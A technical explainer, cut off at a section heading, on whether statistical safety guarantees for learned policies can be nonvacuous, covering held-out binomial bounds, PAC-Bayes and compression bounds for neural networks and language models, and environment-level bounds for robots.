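# Can statistical safety guarantees for learned policies be nonvacuous in practice?

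## What a statistical safety guarantee says, and when it is vacuous

A statistical safety guarantee is an upper limit on how often a learned system fails, stated with a level of confidence and computed from a finite number of observed cases. An example is "With 95 per cent confidence, this robot drops the cup in at most 6 of every 100 attempts." Engineers and regulators want such guarantees because learned systems are hard to vouch for in other ways. Nobody can tell from the weights of a neural network what it will do in an unfamiliar kitchen, and a mathematical proof about its behaviour usually needs access to its internals, which the buyer of a finished product may not have. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes buyers whose vendor supplies the controller as a sealed program, so they can only feed it inputs and watch what it does.

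Counting failures doesn't require such access, and the standard method for turning a count into a limit dates from 1934. But many of the limits computable for modern systems are too high to be useful, and some are absurd, such as an error rate of at most 970 per cent. Statisticians call a limit vacuous when it is no stronger than what was known before collecting data.

### The form of the guarantee

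A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. An image classifier is a simple policy, and a language model that answers prompts is a more complicated one. For each case the policy meets, the evaluator records a loss between 0 and 1, most often 1 for a failure and 0 for anything else. The cases come from some fixed distribution $D$: the prompts that users send, say, or the table-tops on which a robot has to work. The true failure rate $R$ is the average loss over all of $D$. Nobody can observe $R$, because nobody has all of $D$. The evaluator sees only $r$, the average loss on $n$ cases drawn from it. (Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, calls these two quantities the risk and the empirical risk.) A guarantee then has the form

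$$\Pr(R \le \varepsilon) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where the evaluator chooses $\delta$, the confidence parameter, and computes the bound $\varepsilon$ from $r$, $n$ and $\delta$.

All of this assumes that the cases are independent draws from the same $D$. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, identifies this as the only assumption in the theory that nobody can verify. It is easy to violate by accident. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), who test robot arms in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, warn against continuing trials until enough have succeeded. They also warn against testing through a sunset, since the light changes between one rollout (one complete run of the policy) and the next. They advise writing down the number of rollouts and the rule for starting positions before the first one. For language models, the usual problem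 is the prompt set. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that benchmark writers produce many prompts from a few templates, so answers within a family of prompts tend to fail together. With families of 25 prompts and a correlation of only 0.1 within each family, 520 prompts give about as much information as 150 independent ones.

### What the two probabilities refer to

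Alquier gives a typical guarantee: with probability at least 0.99, the risk is at most 0.12. This means that the policy fails on at most 12 per cent of cases drawn from $D$, unless the evaluator happened to draw an unrepresentative sample, which has a probability of at most 0.01. If a thousand laboratories each drew their own sample and did the same calculation, we would expect at most ten to publish a false bound, and they would have no way of knowing it was false. Readers often confuse the two numbers, or take "99 per cent confidence" to mean that the policy is 99 per cent safe.

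A subtler mistake is to say that this particular bound has a 99 per cent chance of being true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, list the equivalent reading of a 95 per cent interval among the common fallacies. The true value is either inside the published interval or outside it, and the 95 per cent describes how often such intervals contain the true value over very many studies, provided that every assumption behind them holds. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* distinguishes the procedure, which is random, from the interval it yields, which is fixed once computed. Assigning a probability to this one bound would also require a prior distribution over possible failure rates. According to a 2026 systematic review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*,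 the misunderstanding was prevalent in every population that researchers had examined, including people with long experience.

In a release decision, $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ address different concerns. GS and colleagues explain this through acceptance testing, where the confidence level, set by $\delta$, controls statistical uncertainty, and the acceptable failure rate, $\varepsilon$, expresses how much risk the buyer will tolerate. Raising the confidence level does not lower the acceptable failure rate.

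### Two bounds from fresh data

The simplest guarantees are held-out bounds, which use fresh cases that played no part in training or selecting the policy. Hoeffding's inequality gives one that works for any loss between 0 and 1. Alquier derives it in a few lines. For any $t>0$, the average of $e^{tn(R-r)}$ over all possible samples is at most $e^{nt^2/8}$. Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity can only rarely be much larger than its average) turns this into

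$$\Pr(R-r>s)\le e^{nt^2/8-nts}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t=4s$, where it equals $e^{-2ns^2}$. Setting that equal to $\delta$ and solving for $s$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R \le r+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

When each case is pass or fail, the evaluator can get a tighter bound, because the exact distribution of the number of failures $k$ in $n$ trials is known. It is binomial, like the number of heads in $n$ flips of a biased coin. The Clopper-Pearson bound is the largest failure rate $p$ at which the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer failures is at least $\delta$. Higher rates are excluded because they would make so few failures less likely than $\delta$.

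Take a case with a few failures. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, a language model from the company Anthropic, which reports that 4 of 328 held-out prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The observed rate is 1.2 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence Hoeffding's inequality adds 6.8 percentage points and gives a bound of 8.0 per cent. The exact calculation gives 2.8 per cent: at that rate one would expect about nine failures, and would see four or fewer only one time in twenty. (Kaur's own interval, 0.33 to 3.09 per cent, is slightly wider at the top because it divides the 5 per cent between both ends.)

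Now take a case with none. If the true rate is $p$, then $n$ trials all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives the closed form in *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024),

$$p = 1-\exp\left(-\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right),$$

which Langford rounds up to $\ln(1/\delta)/n$. At 95 per cent confidence $\ln(1/\delta)$ is 2.996, so the bound is about $3/n$. This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it, for $n$ above 30, to surgeons who were reporting no deaths in their series of operations; a hundred operations without a death are compatible with a death rate of 3 per cent. Kaur applies the same arithmetic to language models. No harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, gives a bound of 0.57 per cent, or one in 174. No harmful answers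 to 2,100 prompts gives 0.14 per cent.

Hoeffding's inequality would have given a bound of 5.4 per cent for the 520 prompts, more than nine times the exact figure. It uses the same margin whatever the observed failure rate, even though counts vary much less when failures are rare. The choice of bound matters much less for rates near the middle of the range. In Langford's example of a weather forecaster who made 38 errors in 100 days, Hoeffding's interval runs from 0.26 to 0.50 and the exact one from 0.30 to 0.47. Safety work deals with failure rates near zero, so evaluators with pass-or-fail data should use the exact bound.

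Graded losses still require Hoeffding's inequality or a similar bound, and the strength of the guarantee then depends heavily on the range of possible values. GS and colleagues ran one simulated navigation policy for 10,000 episodes and observed an average reward of about 26, but could guarantee only that the average was at least −274. The gap is this large because the possible rewards span about 20,000 points.

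The zero-failure formula also shows that raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra trials than lowering the bound on the failure rate. Going from 95 to 99.9 per cent confidence cuts $\delta$ by a factor of fifty and takes 2.3 times as many trials, while cutting the bound by the same factor takes fifty times as many.

### Why a training score needs a penalty

Both bounds assume that the policy was fixed before the test cases arrived. Training violates this assumption because the learning algorithm picks the policy for its good score on the training data. Suppose a thousand candidate policies each fail half the time, independently, and an engineer tries them all on the same ten cases. Each candidate has a 1/1,024 probability of passing all ten, but the chance that at least one does is about 62 per cent. If one does, picking the best score will select a policy that still fails half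 the time.

The classical repair makes the bound hold for every candidate at once. With $M$ candidates there are $M$ chances to be unlucky, so the evaluator divides $\delta$ among them, and Alquier's formula becomes

$$R \le r+\sqrt{\frac{\ln M+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The extra term, $\ln M$, accounts for choosing among $M$ candidates. Langford allows unequal shares, provided that the evaluator sets them before seeing the data. If the weather forecaster had come from the training data with a share of one tenth, the penalty would be mild, widening the exact interval from 0.30–0.47 to 0.26–0.51. The penalty corresponds to the length of the policy's description in a language fixed beforehand, so it is smaller for simple rules, which have short descriptions.

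A bound based on the number of possible models, $M$, can be vacuous even for a small neural network. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, trained networks on 55,000 images to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. One had 471,000 parameters, which is small by current standards. If each parameter takes up 32 bits, the number of possible networks is 2 to the power of about 15 million, so $\ln M$ is about 10.4 million. With $n$ = 55,000 images, $\sqrt{\ln M / 2n}$ is about 9.7, which gives an error rate of "at most 970 per cent".

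A second classical approach replaces the count of settings with the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of inputs that networks of a given shape can label in every possible way. The resulting bounds are also vacuous for the networks in the experiment, because the best known upper limits on this dimension ranged from 26 million to 187 million, and there were only 55,000 training images. Dziugaite and Roy note that the VC dimension is generally at least as large as the number of parameters, so such bounds need about as many training examples as parameters before they fall below 1. On these images, a first layer of 72 units already has more parameters than there are training images.

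Sharper mathematics cannot close the gap for bounds of this type, as another of their experiments shows. They trained a network of the same shape on the same images with randomly assigned labels. It reached a training error of 0.7 per cent and a test error of 51 per cent, no better than guessing. With the true labels, training error was 0.1 per cent and test error 1.8 per cent. A bound that depends only on the size of the network, the number of images and a training error near zero must hold for both networks, so it can never fall much below 50 per cent. A tighter training-data bound has to depend on which weights training found. PAC-Bayes bounds do this by measuring how far the learned policy lies from a prior fixed in advance, and they gave error bounds of 16 to 22 per cent for the networks trained on true labels.

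Fresh images gave about 3 per cent. A held-out bound has no complexity penalty, so a network with a trillion parameters needs no more test cases than one with ten. However, the held-out data can't be used for training. Langford considers this a serious drawback because, for some learning problems, those extra examples would have turned a useless policy into a perfect one.

### Nonvacuous and sufficient

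A bound can be nonvacuous and still too loose to support a decision. Suppose a regulator allows a system one failure in a million uses, and the evaluator proves that it fails in at most 40 per cent of them. The bound is nonvacuous because it excludes failure rates above 40 per cent, but it is 400,000 times higher than the regulator allows. A bound is sufficient for a decision only if it is no higher than the acceptable risk, which statistics cannot determine.

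Real cases come much closer to the threshold. GS and colleagues tested a policy for a simulated car over 10,000 episodes and counted 460 failures, a rate of 4.6 per cent against a threshold of 5 per cent. The exact upper bound on the failure rate, corrected for testing several conditions at once, was 5.1 per cent, so the policy failed the test. Its true failure rate may well be under 5 per cent, so this result does not show that the car is too dangerous. By the same formula, about 17,000 episodes at the same observed rate would have been enough for the policy to pass.

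Vincent and colleagues trained a robot arm to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. With no other red object in view, it succeeded in 38 of 50 rollouts, which gives a success rate of at least 64.1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. A user who requires 60 per cent can accept that. With another red object on the table, it succeeded in 4 of 50, which gives a rate of at least 3.5 per cent. This bound is also nonvacuous, but more rollouts would not help because the robot usually fails in this setting, so the sensible response is to retrain it.

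### What any guarantee needs

The first requirement is enough data, and the rule of three shows how quickly the amount needed grows as the tolerable failure rate shrinks. The second is a sample of test conditions that represents those in actual use. The two figures for the ice-pouring robot are for the same policy, and anyone who had tested it only on the tidy table would have had a valid guarantee for the wrong conditions. For language models, Kaur adds the related condition that passing the test must reflect something more general than having learned to refuse its particular phrasings.

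The third is a loss that captures the harm. The mathematics can't ensure this, because it will bound any quantity the evaluator chooses to count. The same model will have a higher failure rate if the judge applies a stricter standard for what makes an answer harmful. The unit of counting also matters. Kaur notes that the four failures in the Claude 2 figures are prompts, but the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and users receive responses. The card doesn't report enough to calculate the failure rate per response.

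GS and colleagues show that the choice of loss can decide whether a policy passes. They count an episode as failed if the policy either does not complete its task or exceeds a safety budget. The simulated car failed its task in 1.6 per cent of episodes and exceeded the budget in 3.0 per cent, and its bound would have been below the 5 per cent threshold with either type of failure counted alone. A policy for a simulated four-legged walker exceeded the safety budget in 99.8 per cent of episodes, but it would have passed if judged on the task alone, with a failure rate of 1.5 per cent and a bound of 1.8 per cent.

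## Bounds computed from the training data: PAC-Bayes and compression

Langford allows the confidence parameter $\delta$ to be divided unequally among candidate policies, so a training-data bound need not penalise them all equally. If an evaluator gives larger shares to the kind of network that training tends to find, the penalty for those networks can be modest, even though the number of possible networks is unchanged. Compression bounds and PAC-Bayes bounds both work this way.

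### From description length to a penalty

A compression bound sets the shares by description length. Before looking at the data, the evaluator fixes a code, which is a file format for writing policies as strings of bits. Let $C(h)$ be the length in bits of the file for policy $h$. The evaluator gives $h$ the prior weight $P(h)=2^{-C(h)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. If no file is the beginning of another, these weights sum to at most 1, however many policies the code can express.

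The next step applies Hoeffding's inequality to each policy separately, with $\delta P(h)$ in place of $\delta$. For any one policy, the probability that the resulting bound is false is at most $\delta P(h)$. The probability that at least one of the bounds is false is at most the sum of these terms, which is at most $\delta$. (This step is called a union bound.) So with probability at least $1-\delta$ the bounds hold for every policy in the code at once, including whichever one training picks. Since $\ln(1/P(h)) = C(h)\ln 2$, they read

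$$R(h) \le r(h)+\sqrt{\frac{C(h)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $r(h)$ is now the failure rate on the $n$ training examples. For anything as large as a neural network $\ln(1/\delta)$ hardly matters, and the penalty is roughly $\sqrt{C(h)\ln 2/2n}$.

A penalty of 10 percentage points therefore allows one bit of description for every 35 training examples, and a penalty of 1 point allows one bit for every 3,500. The hard part is finding a network that performs well and can be described in so few bits.

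The bound holds for any prior chosen before seeing the data, whether or not it reflects a belief about which policies are good. A bad choice only makes the bound looser. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) start from an ideal code in which $C(h)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $h$. Nobody can compute that length, but the size of any actual compressed file is an upper limit on it, so they use that size plus a small term, $2\ln C(h)$, for marking where the file ends.

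### The general PAC-Bayes form

Writing down a network exactly wastes bits. Many weights can shift a little without changing the network's answers, so their later digits contribute nothing. PAC-Bayes bounds take advantage of this by evaluating a distribution $Q$ over policies instead of a single one. In practice $Q$ is a randomised network that draws fresh weights each time it classifies an image. Write $R(Q)$ and $r(Q)$ for its average true and training failure rates. In the version that Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, credit to David McAllester and Andreas Maurer, for any prior $P$ fixed in advance, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for all $Q$ at once,

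$$R(Q)\le r(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}.$$

The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far $Q$ has moved from the prior. If $Q$ puts all its weight on one policy, the divergence equals $\ln(1/P(h))$ and we recover the compression bound, apart from a small logarithmic term. If $Q$ is instead the prior restricted to a region of weights with prior probability one in a thousand, the divergence is $\ln 1000$, about 6.9, however many parameters the network has. So the penalty is small when training finds a large region of similarly good networks that is not too improbable under the prior.

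### From handwritten digits to language models

Dziugaite and Roy searched for such a region. Their prior was a normal distribution centred on the network's random initial weights, which do not depend on the training images. They trained a network as usual, replaced each weight with a normal distribution, and then minimised the bound by gradient descent, which widened the distributions where this did not raise the error rate too much. For the network with 471,000 parameters, the divergence was 5,144. That corresponds to about 7,400 bits, compared with 15 million for the weights. The bound was 16.1 per cent, and the randomised network's error on test images was 3.4 per cent. They used a tighter version of the theorem; the square-root form above would have given a bound of about 24 per cent. For the network trained on random labels, the divergence was 201,131 and the bound was necessarily vacuous.

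The guarantee covers only the randomised network, which made about twice as many errors on test images as the ordinary network it was derived from.

The next step up was ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) deleted 67 per cent of the parameters of MobileNet, a network small enough for phones, and rounded the rest to a short list of shared values. This shrank the file from 5.93 MiB to 452 KiB. Adding random noise to the remaining weights, as Dziugaite and Roy had done, saved the equivalent of another 102 KiB. The resulting bound on the error rate was 96.5 per cent, which is nonvacuous by a small margin because random guessing is wrong 99.9 per cent of the time. The pruned network was wrong on about 40 per cent of validation images.

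Even that margin depended on the choice of theorem. The square-root formula gives a penalty of about 90 percentage points for 350 KiB and 1.2 million images. Adding the training error of 35 per cent brings the bound to more than 100 per cent. Zhou and colleagues used Olivier Catoni's version of the bound, which is much tighter when the penalty is this large. They estimated that a network with 90 per cent training accuracy would need to fit into about 30 KiB for the bound to have practical value.

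Language models raise two further problems. The first is that they learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the tokens in a document are not independent. Lotfi and colleagues therefore counted whole documents as the data points. The second is that the loss is unbounded. It is $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. To bound it, Lotfi and colleagues mixed the model's predictions with a small share $\alpha$ of uniform guessing over the vocabulary of $V$ tokens. Every token then has a probability of at least $\alpha/V$, so the loss is at most $\log_2(V/\alpha)$, which is about 19 bits for a vocabulary of about 50,000 and an $\alpha$ of 0.1.

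Researchers trained GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, from scratch by adjusting only a short vector of numbers, and then compressed that vector. The upper bound on the model's loss was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 10.53 measured on validation text and 15.62 for uniform guessing. The same method showed that the model's first guess at the next token is wrong at most 96.4 per cent of the time. GPT-2 trained normally scores 4.35 bits per token, but its bound was 70.76, which is vacuous. The nonvacuous guarantee therefore applied to a much worse model, whose text was often ungrammatical.

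A year later, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) got rid of the ungrammatical text by counting tokens instead of documents. It replaced Hoeffding's inequality with Azuma's, which allows each data point to depend on those before it. Its largest dataset had 1.2 trillion tokens, enough to give nonvacuous bounds for models already in public use, with their weights rounded to 2 bits each. For LLaMA2, a family of models from Meta, the bound on first-guess errors was 47.5 per cent at 7 billion parameters and 58.3 per cent at 70 billion. The bound is worse for the larger model because its file is bigger. At 2 bits per weight, the small model takes 14 billion bits and the large one 140 billion, which the formula turns into penalties of about 6 and 20 points. Subtracting these leaves error rates of roughly 41 and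 38 per cent on the text itself, so the larger model predicted better, but its improvement was smaller than the increase in its penalty.

| Work | Network the bound covers | Data | Bound | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | Randomised, 471,000 parameters | 55,000 images | 16.1% error | 3.4% |
| Zhou and colleagues | MobileNet, pruned, rounded and randomised | 1.2 million images | 96.5% error | about 40% |
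| Lotfi and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-2 small, trained in compressed form | Documents from a 9-billion-token corpus | 12.12 bits per token | 10.53 bits |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2024 | LLaMA2-7B at 2 bits per weight | 1.2 trillion tokens | 47.5% first-guess error | about 41% on the same text (estimated from the penalty) |

Counting tokens also weakened the claim. The theorem takes the contexts in the dataset as given and bounds how badly the model would predict if someone redrew the next token after each of them. It doesn't cover contexts outside the dataset, such as the new prompts a deployed model receives. Lotfi and colleagues point out that many different tokens can plausibly follow most contexts, so memorising the text would not be enough for a good bound. They also estimated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found a 97.9 per cent correlation with accuracy on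 other tasks. This is decent evidence that the quantity tracks general ability, but it doesn't guarantee how well a model will do on new prompts.

### Bounds for the unmodified network

All four of these bounds apply to an altered network. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) reports bounds for 30 ImageNet networks exactly as their developers released them. Than and Phan divide the space of images into 200 regions and compute a penalty from how the training images are spread across them. The bounds on error range from 30 to 56 per cent, while the networks' test errors range from 12 to 30 per cent.

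These figures are very probably not valid bounds. With the simplest division into regions, the bound exceeds the training error by 36.65 percentage points for all 30 networks, because the penalty does not depend on the network. Dziugaite and Roy cite experiments in which ordinary training drove the error on randomly labelled ImageNet pictures to nearly zero. The formula would give such a network a bound of about 37 per cent, although its true error rate is 99.9 per cent. The theorem therefore can't hold as stated for networks trained on the images used to compute the bound, though it may well hold for a network fixed before the images were sampled. When Bazinet and colleagues computed the regions on data kept out of training, the bounds were 86.6 per cent for handwritten digits and 90.6 per cent for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, compared with an error rate of 90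 per cent for random guessing on either task.

Bazinet and colleagues have a sounder way to cover the original network. They train a second, simpler network, the surrogate, for which a good bound is available. Whenever the original network $f$ makes an error, either the surrogate $h$ makes one too or the two networks give different answers. Hence

$$R(f)\le R(h)+\Pr(f\text{ and }h\text{ disagree}).$$

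Estimating the second term requires fresh images but no labels, because it only involves comparing the two networks' answers. The exact binomial bound applies to the number of disagreements. A compressed surrogate gave a bound of 3.5 per cent for a network with a test error of 0.5 per cent on handwritten digits. For a network with a test error of 5.8 per cent on CIFAR-10, a compressed surrogate gave a bound of 35.1 per cent and a PAC-Bayes surrogate gave 28.1 per cent.

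The tightest results, 1.8 and 17.4 per cent, came from surrogates trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest, which makes the first term a held-out bound. The compressed surrogates also relied on this idea to some extent. The one for CIFAR-10 was first trained on half of the training images, and the bound counted only an adjustment of roughly 30 bytes learned from the other half. This adjustment improved the network marginally, if at all. If someone labelled the roughly 9,000 CIFAR-10 images that Bazinet and colleagues used to measure disagreement, an ordinary held-out bound on the original network would be about 6.5 per cent. The surrogate method therefore makes most sense where images are plentiful and labels are expensive.

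### A language model trained by reinforcement learning

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, July 2026) gives the result closest to present practice. It bounds the accuracy of a model that answers questions, which is nearer to a policy in use than a model that predicts the next token of existing text. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and the training algorithm makes rewarded answers more probable. The base model was Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, and the four domains were mathematics, programming, general knowledge and translating questions into database queries (text-to-SQL).

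A language model generates its answer by random sampling, so it can answer the same prompt correctly one time and incorrectly the next. The union bound requires a loss that is a fixed function of the policy and the data. Zhu and colleagues obtain one with the standard Gumbel-max trick. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Scaling the scores for temperature, adding independent noise from the Gumbel distribution to each, and taking the token with the highest total is equivalent to sampling from the model's probabilities. The noise distribution does not depend on the model, so all the noise can be drawn in advance. The answer is then a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the model's weights.

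That leaves two sources of sampling error, the choice of prompts and the choice of noise. Zhu and colleagues apply Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound to each. With $m$ training prompts and $k$ noise draws per prompt, the true accuracy is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no lower than the measured accuracy minus

$$\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C(h)\ln 2+2\ln C(h)+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

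They used 64 draws, so the noise adds only an eighth to the penalty for the prompts.

The remaining task was to make $C(h)$ small. The base model existed before the fine-tuning, so the file has to describe only what fine-tuning changed. The usual compact method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weight matrices alone and adds to each a product of two thin matrices. Even these thin matrices take far too much space to describe. Zhu and colleagues first trained a teacher with ordinary LoRA. They then trained a student that could change only 16 numbers in each of 249 matrices, 3,984 numbers in all. The student generated its own answers and was corrected at every token using the teacher's probabilities, whereas reinforcement learning would have given it one reward at the end. Finally, they rounded each number to one of five values and compressed the list. The bound depends only on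 the final file, so the size of the teacher does not matter. Training the student directly by reinforcement learning, without the teacher, lowered the bounds by 15 per cent on average.

The student's file for mathematics came to 7,726 bits, less than a kilobyte. We can recompute the penalty with $\delta = 0.05$. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on a random 4,096 of the training prompts to save computing time, and splitting $\delta$ three ways to allow for this changes $\ln(2/\delta)$ to $\ln(3/\delta)$. The numerator is $5{,}355+18+4=5{,}377$. Dividing by twice the 456,285 prompts and taking the square root gives 0.077, or 7.7 percentage points. The noise adds 1.0 point and measuring on only 4,096 prompts adds 2.2, so the guaranteed accuracy is 10.9 points below the measured accuracy. The same calculation gives the following penalties for the other domains.

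| Domain | Training prompts | Description of the student (bits) | Penalty for prompts (points) | Total below measured accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 7.7 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 4.9 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 5.4 | 8.3 |
| Text-to-SQL | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 3.3 | 6.0 |

The totals agree with the 6 to 11 points that Zhu and colleagues report. They also report a penalty for prompts of 7 to 8 points in all three smaller domains, which is consistent with the file sizes they list for mathematics but not for the other two. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's, so the bounds prove that the model learned something that carries over to new problems of the same kind. The students kept 84 to 97 per cent of their teachers' accuracy.

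Ordinary LoRA weights would have given a vacuous bound. In their blog post on the work, *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Zhu, Alur and Kang calculate that even the smallest LoRA adapter is more than 500 times too large for a penalty of about 10 points. The penalty grows with the square root of the file size, so that adapter's penalty would be more than 22 times as large, or over 220 points. The teachers' adapters were on average 14,796 times the size of the students', which for mathematics implies a penalty of roughly 900 points.

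The base model is part of the prior, so the theorem requires it to be independent of the training prompts. The mathematics problems come from a collection published in 2024, and Qwen3.5 appeared in February 2026. If its developers trained it on some of those problems, the theorem does not strictly apply. A held-out test on the same collection would have the same flaw.

### Would a held-out set do better?

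A held-out set gives a much tighter bound for someone who only wants to know how accurate the model is. Hoeffding's inequality on 4,096 fresh problems gives a margin of 1.9 points at 95 per cent confidence, for a model of any size and with no compression. The training-data penalty for mathematics was 7.7 points, even with more than a hundred times as many problems. Zhu and colleagues also use held-out data when they test a student from one domain on problems from another. The student wasn't trained on those problems, so the formula doesn't need a term for description length.

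The training details make the comparison even more lopsided. Each training stage ran for 200 steps of 64 prompts, or 12,800 prompts. Zhu and colleagues tried three learning rates, so the runs across both stages used at most 76,800 different prompts. At least 83 per cent of the mathematics problems were therefore not used in training. Of the 4,096 problems used to measure accuracy, about 3,400 or more would have been new to the model. Discarding any it had seen would have given a held-out bound about 2.1 points below the measured accuracy, compared with 10.9 points for the published method. A held-out bound could also have covered the teacher, which was the better model.

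When data are scarce, setting some aside may use up examples needed for training, which is Langford's concern, but scarcity also loosens training-data bounds. With 1,000 examples, a penalty of 10 points allows a description of about 24 bits, enough to pick one policy from a list of 17 million but not to describe a neural network. Setting aside 200 of the 1,000 would give a margin of 8.7 points for a network of any size. Scarcity therefore favours a training-data bound only if the policy is very simple or the prior is already close to it. Roboticists have used PAC-Bayes bounds under these conditions.

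Another reply is that the bounds are meant to explain why networks generalise. Zhou and colleagues say that such bounds are usually very loose and that their purpose is to give qualitative evidence about which properties matter. A held-out test shows that a network works on new images, but not why. The compression results suggest a reason, since networks that have learned a real pattern have short descriptions. Zhou and colleagues found that networks trained on more heavily randomised labels lost accuracy faster under compression. Lotfi and colleagues found that the bounds got worse when they shuffled the order of the tokens in their training text. This reply seems right, and it is a good reason for scientists to work on these bounds. But an explanation is less useful to someone deciding whether to release a system, especially when it applies to a compressed GPT-2 at 10.53 bits per token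 and the GPT-2 they want to explain reaches 4.35.

The most important practical reply is that a training-data bound holds for all policies in the code at once, so developers can compare as many as they like. A held-out bound needs an extra $\ln M$ for choosing among $M$ candidates, but this term is small. On 4,096 problems, choosing the best of a thousand models raises the margin from 1.9 to 3.5 points, and choosing the best of a million raises it to 4.5. Matching the 7.7-point training-data penalty would take more than $10^{19}$ candidates. This calculation assumes that the list of candidates is fixed before the test. If developers keep reusing the same test set and adjust the next model in light of the results, the simple correction no longer applies. A training-data bound still holds in that case, as does a held-out bound from a new set of problems.

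### Accuracy is not harm

Each of these results bounds classification errors, next-token loss or the share of correct answers, and none bounds a rate of harmful behaviour. Such a bound is mathematically possible, but the penalty terms are large by the standards of safety work.

Suppose a judge found that the same student, with the same 7,726-bit file, gave no harmful answer to any of the 456,285 mathematics prompts. The square-root formula is too pessimistic when there are no failures, so we can use the zero-failure bound, $\ln(1/\delta)/n$, and replace $\delta$ with $\delta P(h)$ as before. This gives a harm rate of at most 1.2 per cent, or one answer in 85. With the same number of fresh prompts and no harmful answers, the bound would be one in 152,000.

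## Guarantees for robots and agents in environments they have not seen

A flight of 50 time steps gives a robot far fewer than 50 independent data points, because camera frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical and one wrong turn determines what the robot sees next. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2020) avoids this problem by counting each environment, rather than each time step, as one data point.

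### The environment as the data point

An environment here is everything outside the robot that affects a rollout, such as the layout of obstacles, a gust of wind or the object to be grasped. Suppose environments are drawn independently from a distribution $D$. Running a policy in one environment yields a single cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The environment then corresponds to the image in a classification problem, and the cost to the classification error. Time steps within a rollout can depend on one another in any way, because only the cost of the whole rollout enters the bound. The PAC-Bayes theorem applies unchanged, with the number of environments $N$ as the sample size.

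Like Dziugaite and Roy, Majumdar and colleagues train by minimising the bound itself. They fix a prior $P$ over policies and search for the distribution $Q$ that minimises the average cost in the training environments plus the PAC-Bayes penalty. Gradient descent cannot use a cost that jumps from 0 to 1, so for continuous policies they train on a smooth substitute, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and compute the final bound from actual collisions.

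Their first test was a simulated ground vehicle that had to steer between 20 to 40 cylinders using a depth sensor. It chose among 50 simple steering rules, with a uniform prior. These are the results at 99 per cent confidence, with the true collision rate estimated from 100,000 further environments:

| Training environments | Bound on collision rate | Estimated collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
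| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

The bounds are this tight because the learner chooses among only 50 rules. With a uniform prior over them, the divergence is at most $\ln 50$, about 3.9 nats, whereas compressed networks take thousands of bits to describe. When Majumdar and colleagues tuned ten continuous parameters instead, training on 100 environments produced a better policy, with a collision rate of 7.5 per cent, but a worse bound of 22.4 per cent.

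A harder test used a neural network to select where a simulated arm would grasp an object. After training on 2,000 objects, the guaranteed success rate was 70.6 per cent, and the policy succeeded on 82.0 per cent of 1,000 new objects. The same network trained without the penalty succeeded on about 78 per cent, so the penalty seems to have improved the policy as well as helping to certify it. For certification alone, though, the results on the 1,000 new objects give a stronger guarantee, an exact held-out bound of about 79 per cent at the same confidence.

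In the hardware test, a 75-gram drone had to avoid large cylinders for five seconds and land safely. Training in 1,000 simulated environments gave a guaranteed success rate of 88.6 per cent, and the real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights. Those flights are consistent with the guarantee but cannot confirm it, because on their own they show only that the success rate is at least 71.7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The guarantee applies to simulated obstacle courses and transfers to real ones only if the simulator predicts collisions accurately.

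### Why 200,000 rollouts can be 200 data points

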